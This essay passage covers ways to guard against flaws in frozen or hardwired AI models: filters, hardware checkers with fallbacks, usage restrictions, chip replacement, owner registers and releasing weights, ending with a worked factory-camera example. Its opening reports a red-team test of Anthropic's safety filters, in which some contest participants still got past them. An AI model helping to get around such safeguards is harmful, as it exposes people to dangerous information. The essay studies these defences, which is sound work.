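A filter can check the requests sent to a language model and the answers it gives. In 2025, Anthropic tested a pair of trained filters on one of its Claude models with 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get dangerous information. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computation. In a later public contest, a few participants still got past the filters on every question.

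The main advantage of a filter is that its maker can keep updating it after the model is frozen. But the filter needs spare processing capacity, which a battery-powered sensor may not have. If nobody can reach the device to update it, the filter would be frozen too, and attackers could study both for as long as they like.

### A simple checker and a safe fallback

A checker only has to recognise when a decision would be dangerous and switch to something safer, without having to make the difficult decision itself. For example, an AI model in an insulin pump might calculate doses while a separate circuit blocks any dose above a limit the doctor has set. When the circuit blocks a dose, the pump returns to a fixed background rate and sounds an alarm.

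Hardware safeguards can prevent a software error from causing harm. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer treatment, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its software contained an error that was also present in an older machine, the Therac-20. In the Therac-20, the error only blew fuses, because separate hardware circuits prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe state. The designers of the Therac-25 had left out those circuits and relied on software instead.

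Suppose one in every 10,000 doses a model recommends is dangerous, and the checker catches 99% of those. In a million recommendations, 100 are dangerous and the checker misses one. If the checker also wrongly blocks 1% of the safe doses, it interrupts treatment about 10,000 times. The fallback therefore has to be acceptable even when it is used thousands of times, or patients and doctors will find a way to turn the checker off.

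The calculation assumes that the checker is no worse at catching the model's mistakes than at catching other dangerous doses. A dose limit would miss every dangerous dose below it, such as a normal adult dose given to someone who had not eaten. An attacker would look for these cases.

A permanent checker also has to be correct from the start, which is realistic only if it is small. One participant in the LWN discussion estimated that people could make completely bug-free programs of about 100 kilobytes, but only with many years of work. The participant cited 17 kilobytes of start-up code in Nintendo's Wii games console, which took several years to get right. This is one programmer's opinion, but it is consistent with neural network verification, where the most complete proofs are for very small controllers.

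Checkers suit models that output a number or a movement, because an engineer can often state safe limits in a few rules. Medical advice in ordinary language has no such rules, so its checker would have to be another language model, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

Some fallbacks are complete alternatives built into the product. Geer discussed encryption software that contains two methods, so users can switch if somebody breaks one. He observed that the security benefit comes from turning off the broken method, and that the second method must already be in place at both ends of the connection. A chip could likewise hold a large detector and an older, simpler one. The extra detector would take up space, and an attacker who knew a weakness in the simpler detector would try to trigger the switch to it.

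### Limits on where and how people use it

Sometimes an owner can avoid the conditions that trigger a flaw. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration learned that Boeing's 787 could lose all its main electrical power if its generators' control units stayed on for 248 days without a break. That matches the time a counter that goes up 100 times a second would take to overflow at 2^31. Until Boeing corrected the software, airlines had to switch off the power at least every 120 days.

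This worked because the trigger was a single number that every airline could track. A neural network's weaknesses rarely have such clear limits. If testers find that a lung model fails on images from one type of scanner, hospitals can stop using it with that scanner. But the cause may be an unusual setting that is common on those scanners. Hospitals that use the same setting on other scanners could then wrongly believe the model is safe to use.

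Restrictions have to be stated in terms that staff can check. The rule "use only on patients similar to those in the training data" is almost useless to a nurse. Staff can more easily follow a rule that excludes children, patients with metal implants and scans from machines installed after 2027, and the device can enforce parts of it automatically. But that rule may exclude many people for whom the model would have worked well, some of whom may have no good alternative.

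### Replacement parts and lists of owners

The KA-SAT attack left the modems physically intact, and a factory update could have restored them. But Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 new ones because that was the fastest way to get customers back online, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. Replacing a cheap and accessible product can be better than repairing it, even when repair is possible.

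Replacement is much cheaper if only one part has to change. For this reason, pay-television companies put the secrets that unlock their channels on removable smart cards. When pirates learned to copy a card, the company could mail new cards to its subscribers without replacing their receivers. A maker of hardwired models could also put the chip on a removable card, as Taalas did in its servers.

If the model is on a removable card, the connection between the card and the rest of the product has to stay the same for years, which limits how different a new model can be. Attackers could also insert a card of their own, so the product should check that each card is genuine. The certificates used for that check must remain valid for as long as the product is in use. In an implant or a sealed waterproof sensor, the opening needed for a removable card may be more dangerous than the flaw that a new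 card would fix.

Replacing devices also requires finding them. When Medtronic offered replacements for its vulnerable insulin pumps, distributors were still looking for some of the patients. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, consumers return, repair or replace only about 6% of recalled products that have already reached them. The share rises to about half when the company can contact every buyer directly.

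A useful register would record each unit's serial number and the exact version of its weights, because two cameras that look identical may contain different models, and only one may need a new chip. Makers also need to know when a product changes owners, but families who sell an old baby monitor are unlikely to report the sale, and some buyers would reasonably object to a permanent record of what they own.

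A model that runs on ordinary computers is easier to replace than a chip, but removing it from a large organisation can still take months. The Department of War allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The department could set that deadline because it could order its staff and contractors to comply, but the maker of a home camera has no such authority over its customers.

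### Release of code or weights

Geer argued that if a company abandons its software, the code should become open source so that someone else can repair it. He compared abandoned software to an abandoned car or bank account, which eventually passes to someone else. He considered opening the code a bad option, but better than the alternatives.

Linksys released the source code of its WRT54G router in 2003, while it was still selling the router, because the firmware contained open-source software whose licence required this. Volunteers used the code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on many other routers. The project has kept some routers secure long after their makers stopped updating them. But volunteer support can also end, and OpenWrt eventually dropped the WRT54G because newer versions need more memory than it has.

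Readers of the LWN discussion objected to Geer's idea because releasing old code helps attackers find flaws, which may happen before volunteers can write the repairs. They also objected that many people run outdated versions of software that has always been open source, so a repair may exist without reaching them. Another reader replied that people avoid large upgrades, such as a new version of Windows, but might accept a small security patch.

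Code alone is not enough if the device accepts only firmware signed by the original maker. Geer raised a related question about who gets the keys when a company that issues security certificates goes bankrupt. Publishing a signing key would let attackers sign firmware too. Transferring the key to a successor would be safer, as would letting owners install their own key by pressing a button on the device.

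For a frozen model, the equivalent release includes the weights exactly as the chip stores them. Outsiders would also need the maker's tests to tell whether a repair had damaged something else. Medical test images may contain private information that the maker cannot publish, so a regulator or hospital group might have to run the tests on the outsiders' behalf.

Publishing weights makes it easier to design inputs that fool the model. This adds less risk if attackers can already copy the model from a device, as Guyomard and colleagues did with Google's nudity detector, than if nobody has managed to read the weights from the chip. If the chip also has no rewritable memory and no replaceable part, publication helps attackers while owners have no way to install a repair.

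### A camera with a hardwired detector

A hypothetical company has sold 20,000 cameras to factories. Each camera monitors the area around an industrial robot and stops the robot if a person crosses a painted line. The person detector is hardwired into a chip, but the company can still update the camera's ordinary firmware.

In the third year, several factories buy safety jackets with a new chequered pattern, and an inspector notices that a robot kept moving as a worker wearing one approached. Tests show that the detector misses one in 50 people wearing the jacket. The jackets become popular, and soon one person in a chequered jacket crosses the line at each site every day, so the 20,000 cameras miss 400 people a day. Most of them are unharmed because they keep away from the robot's arm, but the company cannot rely on that.

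| Measure | People missed per day at all sites | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the cameras from the network | 400 | Nothing, but it does not help |
| Ban the jackets near robots | 20 | 95% of people following the rule |
| Stop the robot with a pressure mat | 0.4 | A mat that fails once in 1,000 steps |
| Ban the jackets and use the mat | 0.02 | Both of the above |
| Replace the chips in 15,300 cameras | 94 | A removable chip and a list of owners |

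Disconnecting the cameras from the network would not protect against the jacket, because its image reaches the detector through the lens. It would make matters worse, since the company could no longer update the cameras' firmware.

A ban on the jackets can start the same day. It cuts misses by 95% if staff follow it 95% of the time, but visitors and contractors may not hear about it. The ban also covers only the pattern that the inspector noticed.

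The pressure mat is more reliable because it responds to weight, so a jacket that fools the camera has no effect on it. Together with the ban, it would reduce misses to about one every 50 days. Factories that installed mats along with the cameras would have had this protection before anyone knew about the flaw. Other factories would have to buy mats and stop their robots to install them.

Until then, the company can use a firmware update to bypass the detector and stop the robot whenever anything large moves across the line. This protects people whatever jacket they are wearing, but it also stops the robot for pallets. If 30 pallets cross the line each day and each stop lasts two minutes, the factory loses an hour of production a day. Managers may accept that for a week but probably not for a year.

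If the chip has rewritable memory for an adapter, the company could train one to recognise the jackets. It would have to test the adapter for new errors, such as missing people in ordinary clothes, before sending it to factories where the detector has no backup. If the chip lacks that memory, the company would need new chips. Making them could take two months at the speed Taalas reports, and training and testing the new detector would add more time.

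Suppose a new chip costs $60 and a technician's visit costs $140. If the chip is on a removable card, replacing all 20,000 would cost $4 million. A chip that is soldered in place would require a complete new camera, and at $600 per camera plus the visit, the total would be $14.8 million. The company might then be tempted to recommend the ban and do nothing else.

The company has contact details for the owners of 17,000 cameras, and 90% of them accept a new chip. That corrects 15,300 cameras. The remaining 4,700 still miss 94 people a day if their owners take no other measures. Most of those owners do not know about the flaw, so they have no reason to ban the jackets or buy a mat.

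If the cameras had a ten-year expiry date, the remaining ones could run for another seven years and miss about 240,000 people. On expiry, each camera would have to stop the robot as well as stop watching for people. Releasing the detector's weights would let researchers search for other patterns that it misses and let another company make replacement chips if the original maker closed. This would not help with the 3,000 cameras whose owners the company cannot contact.
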